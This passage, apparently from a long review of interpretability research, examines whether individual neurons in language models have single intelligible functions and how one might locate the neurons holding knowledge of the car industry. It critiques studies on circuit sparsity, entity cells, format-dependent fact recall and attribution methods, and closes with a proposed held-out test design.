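The V-shape explanation could be put to the same test that sleekness failed. If it is right, V shapes on other things, such as a collar or a paper plane, should also activate the neuron. But even then the neuron would not be specific to cars, because it would represent a single concept, the V shape, and serve two subjects. Cammarata's "clean" means that a neuron's uses are related for an intelligible reason, but a subject region needs neurons whose uses also stay within the subject. The argument could still help someone looking for a car region predict the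 overlap between subjects. Car neurons would overlap with neurons for trucks, engines or German companies, and not with neurons for sonnets.

The essay drew both enthusiasm and sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to the same news report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects mainly to the impression it gives of the field, and says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Researchers could know what most single neurons respond to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

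### Counting the jobs of a neuron in a language model

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, so the audit counted the two signs, or "poles", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

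Better tools and newer models explain some of that difference, but the figure also depends on definitions, as Cammarata admits. A neuron for the Titanic fires strongly on texts about the ship and weakly on texts about other voyages or steam engines. Counting only the strong activations gives it one function, but including the weak ones may give it several. A hypothetical Volkswagen neuron that fired weakly on motorways and German trade unions would still count as having one main function, even though it also responded to subjects outside the car industry.

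Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, tried to define a neuron's "job" more precisely. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later components used its output, then grouped the neuron's firings into "modes" with similar causes and uses. Firings on two texts about different topics can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

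They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied, and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage done by switching it off. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

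The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for mapping a subject. Random text is rarely about cars, so even the vague description "something to do with vehicles" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Volkswagen. A harder test would use passages about Toyota, tractors and motor insurance. The simulation result is more informative, because a vague description would lead to wrong predictions of how strongly the neuron responds at many tokens.

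These results may not hold for all kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how accurate such descriptions would be for gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. This uncertainty is a serious problem for safety work, which has to deal with unusual situations. It matters less for mapping a model's knowledge of the car industry, because most writing about cars is ordinary text.

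Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition makes sense in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more because hundreds of thousands of neurons write into its few thousand dimensions. If the neurons were compressed as well, Linsefors argues, interference would create too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of compression. On this account, the directions for "gearbox" and "kidney" could overlap slightly in the stream even though separate neurons write them. The argument is mainly theoretical, but it explains how the older evidence for superposition and the newer evidence for tidy neurons could both be right.

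### How many neurons does an answer take?

A neuron might have a clear function and still have little effect by itself. If every answer depended on half the model acting together, a list of car neurons would be of little use.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that is enough for one simple task in Llama 3.1 8B. The task is to continue a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". For each neuron, they estimated its effect on the model's preference for the right verb, using an attribution method. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, called this set a circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activation. If $m$ is the average lead of the right verb's score over the wrong one's, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

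$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ the model with all the neurons fixed at their averages. A circuit that preserves the whole preference scores 1. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone, which should bring the score close to 0.

About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, and SAE features did no better. Earlier studies had found that circuits built from neurons were much larger than those built from SAE features, partly because the studies used the entries of the feed-forward layer's output vector, each of which already adds together the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' individual activations $a_i(x)$ instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

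This doesn't show that 200 neurons can write a sentence, because the test phrases follow fixed templates, and the average activations probably supply much of what the phrases have in common, such as the expectation of a verb. The circuit has to supply only the difference between "have" and "has". The example also shows how a sentence about cars can depend on neurons that hold no information about cars. Without the agreement circuit, the model would get the verb wrong whether the subject was "cars", "kidneys" or "contracts".

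Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers a question that requires knowledge, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. By analogy, a question about where the maker of the Golf has its headquarters should involve a set of neurons for the unstated intermediate step, "Volkswagen".

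Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs to process a token. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

That experiment used one model, and it left untouched an extra expert that is active for every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculates that once this shared expert counts too, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all of them together brings the share needed down to 12%. The group then took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller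 share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose as well:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
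| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Whether this counts against "clean" depends on what one wants. The essay's main claim is about what each neuron does, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested, though the group plans a labelling study. For a car region, the number of neurons matters more than the share. The largest Gemma 3 model must use more than a few hundred neurons to read the word "gearbox". A few hundred could at most be the part specific to cars, on top of a very large amount of general machinery. The 2.9% budget is also arbitrary, and a more generous one would give smaller numbers.

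In two mixture-of-experts models, the group found that neurons looked unusually selective only when it measured them on the tokens that the router had sent to their expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens into groups, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

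### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most of the older evidence for polysemantic neurons came from collecting texts that make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, looked at the neuron's output instead. A neuron's output vector never changes, so the neuron may fire on unrelated texts and still contribute the same thing to all of them.

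The main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with theology, but in both cases its output adds "John". A lot of earlier research relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron fires, and such a description of this neuron doesn't mention John. The sign of the activation also matters. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

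Shone and Dunlap use a tool called the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, to see what a vector contributes. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a result changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts to estimate which words a given vector makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average, and offer an improved version. Shone and Dunlap also switch neurons off, and move neurons' outputs to other layers to see whether the outputs keep their effect.

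The study found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, so it is rare for a single output vector to blend, for example, "gearbox" and "kidney" and add both to every car text. Because the vector is fixed, a neuron also can't add "gearbox" in one text and "kidney" in another, unless one comes from the vector and the other from its reverse. The study also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would allow researchers to compare a neuron that adds "Volkswagen" in layer 12 with one that does so in layer 25.

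The John neuron is about as clear as a neuron can be, but it belongs to no subject, which counts against the idea that each neuron serves one. A car region would have the same problem wherever a name is shared. Suppose a model has a neuron that adds "Ford" for the carmaker, the American president and the actor. Removing it as a car neuron would damage answers about politics and film, but keeping it would leave part of the model's knowledge of the car industry intact.

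Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, which made their contributions interpretable. In the Golf example, one would expect neurons for German companies, hatchbacks and Volkswagen's other models to each contribute to the right answer, so no single neuron would store the fact that Volkswagen makes the Golf. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that a model usually has more than one set of layers that can retrieve a fact. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) add that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

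### One neuron for Barack Obama

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, April 2026) seems to contradict all this. The study found single neurons whose suppression made a model forget one person or place. The paper calls these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", an old idea in neuroscience that one brain cell might stand for one's grandmother.

To find the cell for Barack Obama, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation $a$ into a standard score $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

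$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of }z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of }z}.$$

A neuron scores highly if it fires strongly and consistently, whatever the prompt asks about the person. With made-up numbers, a neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 200. One with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores only 24, although it fires more strongly on average.

They did this for 200 well-known names in seven models. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The neuron for Obama was number 10,941 in layer 2. When the researchers multiplied its activation by −3, their measure of how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump barely moved (0.996). For 131 of the 200 names, changing the neuron caused a substantial loss of recall specific to that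 name without disrupting the rest of the model.

Multiplying a neuron's output by −3 is a stronger intervention than switching it off, because the neuron then adds the reverse of its usual contribution at three times the strength. This could push the model away from Obama even if other neurons would normally be enough to identify him. So the experiment shows that the neuron has a strong and specific influence, but not that it is necessary.

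The opposite experiment is more persuasive. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to an average over many entities, and then activated one entity's cell. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. Of 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, activating the right cell restored 63.3%. The average vector alone restored 1.8%, as did activating another entity's cell. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best strength for each entity from a range that went up to 200. But the wrong cells restored almost nothing, so strong activation alone does not explain the result.

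The neurons mostly respond to an identity rather than a particular spelling. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, as did variants of "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages. In the published list, however, Madrid shares its top neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method looks only at the last token of a name, so these neurons may be detecting "Madrid", "Japan" and "Troy" regardless of the words before them. A search for Aston Martin's neuron might similarly find one that responds to people called Martin.

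Yona and colleagues also found candidate cells in the early layers of the other six models, but suppressing and activating them had weaker effects. One of those six is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the John neuron. The list is skewed towards famous people and places. It includes only six organisations, none of them a carmaker, so it is unknown whether Volkswagen has a cell.

Entity cells can exist even if facts are distributed. An entity cell acts early in recall, when the model identifies what a name refers to. Yona and colleagues describe their cells as giving access to distributed factual circuits. On this account, suppressing the Obama cell would block access to the model's knowledge of Obama, which is stored elsewhere. If Volkswagen has such a cell, it could switch access to all the model's knowledge of the company on or off, but that knowledge would still be spread over many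 later neurons.

### Does the way a question is asked matter?

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a language model has a single entry for each fact and uses it however the question is asked, as a library catalogue has one entry for each book. They used five kinds of fact, including the city where a company has its headquarters, and asked for each fact in several formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing from a list, picking the wrong option and judging whether a statement is true.

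If all formats drew on one stored copy of a fact, they should all benefit when the model learns it. The researchers checked this on saved copies of two OLMo models from 105 stages of training. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first stage at which the model reliably produces fact $f$ in format $t$. A single store predicts

$$E(f,t)\le\max\big(E(f,\bar t),\,E(\cdot,t)\big),$$

where $E(f,\bar t)$ is the first stage at which the model produces the fact in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the stage at which it becomes competent at format $t$ in general. For example, suppose a model can answer an open question about Volkswagen's headquarters from stage 40 and becomes competent at multiple choice at stage 60. It should then pick Wolfsburg from a list by stage 60.

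The smaller model missed this deadline in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it, and the larger one in 50.3%. These rates are weaker evidence for separate copies than they sound, because the researchers considered a model competent at a format once it could reliably produce 25% of the facts in it. A model that has only just reached this point will still miss many facts because it is bad at the format. With a stricter threshold for producing a fact, the larger model's rate also fell to 33.5%, although fewer cases remained. A separate statistical test on the smaller model is harder to explain without separate copies. If only the familiarity of the fact and the difficulty of the format mattered, their effects would add up to the model's performance. They did not, and in the finished model the particular combination of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation.

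Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for the components responsible. For each combination of a fact and a format, an optimisation procedure chose a small set of neurons and attention heads. The procedure rewarded sets whose removal spoiled that answer and whose activations could restore it when the researchers blanked out the name in the question. It penalised sets that affected the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. The researchers tested the sets on wordings that the procedure had not used.

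Every model tested had such sets. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29 to 89%, depending on the format, and accuracy on the others by at most 8%. Restoring the set's activations recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy. If this carries over to cars, removing a set could leave a model unable to state where Volkswagen has its headquarters but still able to recognise "Volkswagen's headquarters are in Wolfsburg" as true.

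These experiments don't rule out a shared core. The search penalised any component that mattered for several formats, so it would have rejected an entity cell for Volkswagen even if one existed. The restored activations don't rule out a shared core either, because they came from a run in which the model had processed the name and all the shared early neurons had already had their effect. The results show that part of the route from a name to an answer depends on the format, but not that each format has a complete copy of the fact. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many different sets could support the same fact.

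Sets for judging or choosing among given answers overlapped more with other combinations (0.21, where 0 is perfect separation) than sets for producing an answer did (0.11). The effect of removing a set also depended on whether the model reasoned before it answered. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the set for the format in use cut accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11 to 31% with reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning apparently uses several routes to a fact, so it depends less on any one route but can be affected by damage to more of them.

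### What a region for cars could be made of

Suppose all these results carry over to cars, and a model has to say which company makes the Golf. An early neuron might respond to the Golf as a particular car. Further neurons would add attributes, some about cars, such as "hatchback", and some useful in many subjects, such as "German" or "large company". A late neuron might add "Volkswagen", and the same neuron would do so in a text about emissions law or the history of Lower Saxony. Other neurons would make the answer fit the form of the question, and thousands more would do work that the model needs for almost any sentence.

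The neurons for particular models, makers and parts would be the best candidates for a car region. They could be scattered over many layers and still form a set that has little to do with other subjects. Neurons for "German" or "Ford" would be borderline cases, and measurement alone could not determine whether they belong. Someone trying to remove knowledge of cars without side effects would leave them out, while someone trying to find everything that an answer about cars depends on would include them.

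Model size should also matter. If neurons in language models divide the way Cammarata saw in image networks, a small model might have a few neurons for vehicles in general, while a large one would have separate neurons for pickup trucks, brake systems and dealerships. As models grow, the region would then include more neurons, each more specific. If Cammarata is wrong and many neurons do combine unrelated concepts, a list of neurons would be the wrong way to define the region, and one would have to use SAE features or other directions instead.

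Which neurons make up the region might also depend on the question. If the model uses partly different neurons for different answer formats, a list compiled from multiple-choice questions about cars could miss some that it uses to write an explanation of how a differential works.

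## How would one find the neurons that hold automotive knowledge?

Researchers look for the neurons behind a piece of knowledge in two main ways. They can run the model on questions and score each neuron by its effect on the right answers, or they can search the weights for vectors that resemble the subject's vocabulary, without running the model. Both methods would be fairly easy to adapt to the car industry.

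### Scoring neurons by their effect on an answer

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the scoring approach in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, using BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and recorded the probability it assigned to the right answer. One of their sentence patterns, "[X] is a product of [Y]", could also test knowledge of cars, as in "The Golf is a product of Volkswagen".

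Let $\bar a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ when the model reads the sentence, and let $P(a)$ be the probability of the right answer when researchers set this neuron's activation to $a$. The neuron's score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In a technique called integrated gradients, one raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal level in steps, measures at each step how sensitive the answer is to the activation, and adds up the results. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps.

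Measuring a neuron's effect only at its normal activation could be misleading. Suppose the probability of "Volkswagen" climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 as a neuron goes from zero to half its normal activation, then stays at 0.9 as the activation rises to normal. A small change around the normal activation makes no difference, so the neuron would seem irrelevant. The integral from zero to the normal activation includes the full increase of 0.7.

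If only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals $P(\bar a_i)-P(0)$, which is how much probability the answer would lose with that neuron switched off. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every neuron. Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine wordings, so they presumably scaled many neurons together. In that case, a neuron's score is its share of a joint effect and only approximates the loss from switching off that neuron alone.

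A neuron can also score highly because of how a sentence is worded. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings of each fact on average. They kept only the neurons that reached at least 20% of the highest score in at least about 70% of the wordings. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Setting neurons picked only for their high activation to zero changed that probability by only 1.5%.

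The study reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but the researchers had adjusted the 70% threshold until the average fell between two and five. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied the same procedure, with the same target, to rules of grammar. A short list of neurons is therefore partly a result of the settings, whatever one is looking for.

The filter also assumes that a fact's neurons stay the same when the fact is worded differently. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found many facts whose neurons mostly change with the wording, and it found them with every localisation method and model it examined. For such a fact, the neurons found with "Who makes the Golf?" may differ from those found with "The Golf is a product of".

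In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) raises the more basic objection that a neuron can influence an answer without storing it. Balogh scored the neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, despite answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh explains that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so the right answer becomes more likely without them. The scores of single neurons need not add up when 20 are removed at once, which may be why removing high-scoring neurons helped. The test covers only the last layer of one small model, where the prediction is nearly complete. Still, a list of high-scoring neurons for the Golf could consist largely of neurons that would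 also score highly for the capital of Ireland.

### From single facts to school subjects

Chen and colleagues designed their method, Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), to filter out such general neurons and to handle answers longer than one word.

The method first turns every question into multiple choice, so that there is only one probability to explain. An answer such as "It lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds" consists of many tokens, each with its own probability, but if it is option C of four, the model only has to output the letter C. Chen and colleagues drew the wrong options from the same subject. They also used three wordings of the instructions and shuffled the options, so that the scores would depend less on a particular letter.

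Chen and colleagues then scored each neuron by leaving its gate unchanged and scaling the other factor of its activation up from zero in 16 steps. They added each neuron's scores from the three wordings and divided the sum by the total for all neurons, so that scores could be compared across questions. The neurons with at least 20% of the highest score form the question's "cluster".

They then multiplied each neuron's score by a discount,

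$$\log\frac{|C|}{n+1},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clusters, one per question, and $n$ is the number of clusters that contain the neuron. With 100 questions, a neuron found in 4 clusters gets $\log(100/5)\approx 3.0$. One found in 99 gets $\log(100/100)=0$, so its final score is zero however strongly it affects the answers. Search engines use a similar formula to give little weight to words that occur in almost every document.

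Finally, Chen and colleagues took the 20 neurons with the highest final scores and dropped any that occurred in more than 30% of the clusters. The "common neurons" they dropped promoted words such as "in" and "and", the names of months, or the option letters.

The discount makes a subject region harder to find because it also penalises neurons that the model uses across a whole subject. Suppose the pool contains all 552 of the study's school questions. A neuron found in all 100 biology questions and nowhere else gets a discount factor of about 1.7, while a neuron found in a single question gets about 5.6. If both have the same attribution score, the single-question neuron's final score is more than three times as high. If the pool contained only biology questions, the 30% rule would remove the general biology neuron. Likewise, a search that used only car questions would remove any neuron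 that the model uses for cars in general.

### How selective were the neurons?

Chen and colleagues applied QRNCA to Llama-2-7B with 100 questions from each of five high school subjects and 52 from computer science. It returned between 11 and 14 neurons per question on average, depending on the subject. They switched these neurons off and compared the effect on the question itself with the effect on random questions from other subjects. They did the same with neurons chosen in other ways:

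| How the neurons were chosen | Change in probability of the right answer, same question | Change, unrelated questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.06% | +0.11% | 0.55 |
| Attribution as in Dai and colleagues, adapted to multiple choice | −85.70% | −85.34% | 1.0 |
| QRNCA without the discount | −82.82% | −74.09% | 1.1 |
| QRNCA with common neurons left in | −59.34% | −33.59% | 1.8 |
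| QRNCA | −27.65% | −4.95% | 5.6 |

The adapted older method found neurons whose alteration damages every answer equally, probably because they help the model output a letter. Each filter then reduces the damage to unrelated questions more than the damage to the question itself. The remaining neurons are fairly selective, but their effect is much weaker. Switching off the QRNCA neurons flipped only 18.2% of the model's predictions, and doubling their activations flipped only 12.6%.

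When Chen and colleagues doubled the activations, the ratio for school subjects was 4.4. They also ran the experiment on 600 factual questions in six languages, where the neurons were far more selective. The ratio there was 36.0 for switching the neurons off and, according to the paper, 41.2 for doubling their activations. The 41.2 seems to be an error, since dividing the two averages it is based on (248.64% and 6.91%) also gives 36.0.

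The ratio of 5.6 doesn't show that Llama-2 has biology neurons. Chen and colleagues measured the neurons' effects on the same questions they had used to find them, and compared these only with the effects on questions from other subjects. If the neurons mattered for one question about the electron transport chain and for no other biology question, the ratio would be just as high. One has to test neurons on new questions about a subject to find out whether they belong to it.

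In one experiment, Chen and colleagues did use new questions. They pooled each subject's neurons, added up how strongly the probability of each option depended on them, and picked the option with the highest total. This answered 96% of the questions correctly in biology, 67% in chemistry and 89% in geography, almost as many as the whole model got right. But there were only about 20 questions per subject, and the wrong options came from other subjects, so one could answer a biology question by recognising which option sounds like biology. Chen and colleagues compared the result with guessing and with the full model, but not with the neurons of another subject, which might have done as well.

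The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the heatmap on which Chen and colleagues saw "visible localized regions" can show only which layers the neurons are in. The neurons for school questions were most numerous in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30, which doesn't quite match the regions Chen and colleagues point out on the heatmap, in layers 10 to 15. The count combines all six subjects, so it suggests where the model deals with school questions in general. If each subject had its own region by depth, the neurons for biology would be most numerous in different layers from those for physics.

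The overlap between subjects is better evidence, and it counts against separate regions. Any two subjects shared between 35% and 49% of their neurons, while any two languages shared between 2% and 13%. Chen and colleagues conclude that single neurons often store concepts from several subjects. But the shared neurons could have more to do with exam questions in English than with knowledge, especially since some neurons for option letters survived the filters. Either way, if cars follow the same pattern as school subjects, a list of car neurons made with QRNCA would probably share many neurons with one for physics or geography.

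### Searching the weights for a word

In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (2024), Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues searched for knowledge in a model's weights without running the model. A model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and each neuron reads and writes through weight vectors with the same number of dimensions. Earlier research had suggested that both kinds of vector can be interpreted in the same space. If so, neurons that deal with chief executives should have weight vectors that point in roughly the same direction as the vector for the token "CEO".

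The researchers looked up the vector for "CEO" and computed its cosine similarity to the input vector of every neuron in every layer. They set the closest vectors to zero and asked the model to name the chief executives of 500 large American companies. As controls, they set equal numbers of random vectors to zero, and they asked the model about the capitals of countries. They repeated the search with output vectors and with other queries, such as stock tickers and film directors.

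In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, removing the closest 2% of input vectors reduced accuracy on the CEO questions to 7% without reducing accuracy on the questions about capitals. Removing a random 2% left CEO accuracy at 87%. (These figures seem to be relative to the intact model, since even a small GPT-2 starts near 100%.) The other seven models showed the same pattern, though not always as clearly. In GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, accuracy fell to 14% on CEOs but also to 71% on capitals.

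The search looks less precise when the control is closer to business than capitals are. In the five models for which Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report this comparison, removing 2% of the vectors for "CEO" cut accuracy on stock tickers by about half, compared with about 10% on capitals. Removing the vectors for tickers instead cut accuracy on CEOs by about 70%. The search had apparently found vectors that matter for facts about listed companies in general. Someone who searched for "car" and used only capitals as a control could easily conclude that they had found car neurons when the neurons were for vehicles, machines or brand names.

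Searching for a subject takes more than one word, and several words can be combined by averaging their vectors. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues did this with 24 offensive tokens to find weights behind offensive language. Removing about 1% of the output vectors closest to this average made the models less toxic. But in OPT-6.7B it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.6 to 64.1 on Wikipedia articles. Removing the vectors closest to an average of "car", "gearbox" and "dealership" might damage predictions of unrelated text just as much.

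The words would also be hard to choose, since tokens such as "Golf" and "autom" aren't specific to cars. More seriously, many neurons have output vectors that don't resemble any word. When Chen and colleagues translated the output vectors of their middle-layer neurons into tokens, they got fragments such as "archivi" and "Kontrola", with no visible link to the school subjects. A search by word vectors would probably miss these neurons.

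The Bloomberg method also doesn't work on the gated layers of most current models. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, offer a method that does, called ROTATE. It also tries to separate the different concepts in one neuron. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector $w$ by the model's output matrix $U$ gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the neuron stands for a single concept, a few tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to average. A statistic called kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores, is high in such cases. ROTATE looks for a vector $v$, a rotated version of $w$, that minimises

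$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1-\cos(v,w).$$

The first term rewards a peaked set of scores, and the second keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After each round, the method hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times per vector. In an invented example, a neuron for "Ford" might split into one direction that gives high scores to "Mustang" and "Chevrolet" and another that gives high scores to "Nixon" and "Carter". Someone looking for car neurons could then keep only the first direction.

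Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each ROTATE direction and write texts to match the description. These texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did for 46 to 71% of the directions, depending on the model and layer. Features from sparse autoencoders reached 33 to 49%, and a random baseline at most 25%. ROTATE did better than the sparse autoencoders, but roughly half of its descriptions still failed in three of the four layers tested. It would be useful for shortlisting car neurons, which one would then have to test on real questions.

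### A proposed test for cars

The closest published work to a map of car neurons is *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024). It looked for neurons specific to each of five kinds of image, including "auto driving", in two models that answer questions about pictures. It selected neurons by how their activity was divided among the five kinds, and counted 1,536 driving neurons in the language part of one model and 1,567 in the other. These neurons concern scenes on the road, not the car industry, and they may not even be specific to driving. The driving questions came with several pictures each and an additional role description in the prompt, so some of the neurons could have responded to the format. Switching off the driving neurons in the language part raised the score on driving questions from 20.6 to 24.2 in both models.

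What follows is a proposal for a better test. It would use questions about cars, aviation, rail, law and cooking, with 400 from each subject. All of them should be questions that the intact model answers correctly, because otherwise there is nothing to lose. Half of each subject's questions would serve to find neurons, and the other half to test them. A further group would mention cars without requiring any knowledge of them:

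| Test questions | Example | Confound it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, held out | Which part lets the driven wheels turn at different speeds? | The neurons belong to the particular questions used to find them |
| Aviation and rail | Which company makes the A320? | The neurons serve vehicles, engines or manufacturers in general |
| Law and cooking | Which ingredient makes bread rise? | The neurons serve every factual question |
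| Car words only | A car costs €20,000 and the price rises by 5%. What does it cost now? | The neurons respond to the word "car" |

The held-out questions should differ in kind as well as in wording. If the search uses questions about makers and models, the test could use questions about gearboxes and recalls. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They disrupted the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model only on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same group and by 2.5% on tasks from other groups. These groups are kinds of thinking, not subjects, so we can't predict from this result what would happen with cars. But the result can't be an effect of testing neurons on the same questions used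 to select them, whereas QRNCA's ratio can.

The multiple-choice questions should all have the same instructions, four options and a similar number of tokens, with correct answers spread evenly over the letters. This removes the confound in the driving study. The wrong options should come from the same subject as the right one, so that the model can't find the answer just by recognising the subject. Part of the test should ask for free-form answers as a check, because Elhelo and colleagues found that the neurons behind a fact depend partly on the format of the question.

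To select the neurons, one could compute integrated gradients as in QRNCA but replace the discount with a comparison between subjects. If $\bar A_i(s)$ is the average score of neuron $i$ on the search questions for subject $s$, its car score would be

$$\bar A_i(\text{cars}) - \max_{s\neq \text{cars}} \bar A_i(s).$$

A neuron that helps with many car questions and little else would score highly. A neuron for "engine" would lose most of its score because it also helps with aviation questions. Neurons that produce option letters would score about zero because they help equally in every subject. Chen and colleagues' method took about two minutes per question on three older graphics cards, so the 1,000 search questions would take about 33 hours for a model the size of theirs.

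Han and colleagues used a faster score, called attribution patching, which compares two versions of a question with different answers. For each neuron, it multiplies the difference in activation between the two versions by how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. The results depend heavily on which questions are paired. Comparing "Who makes the Golf?" with "Who makes the Corolla?" would find neurons that distinguish one car from another, but a neuron that represents "car" would have the same activation in both and score zero. To find that neuron, one would have to pair the Golf with something other than a car, such as the A320 airliner.

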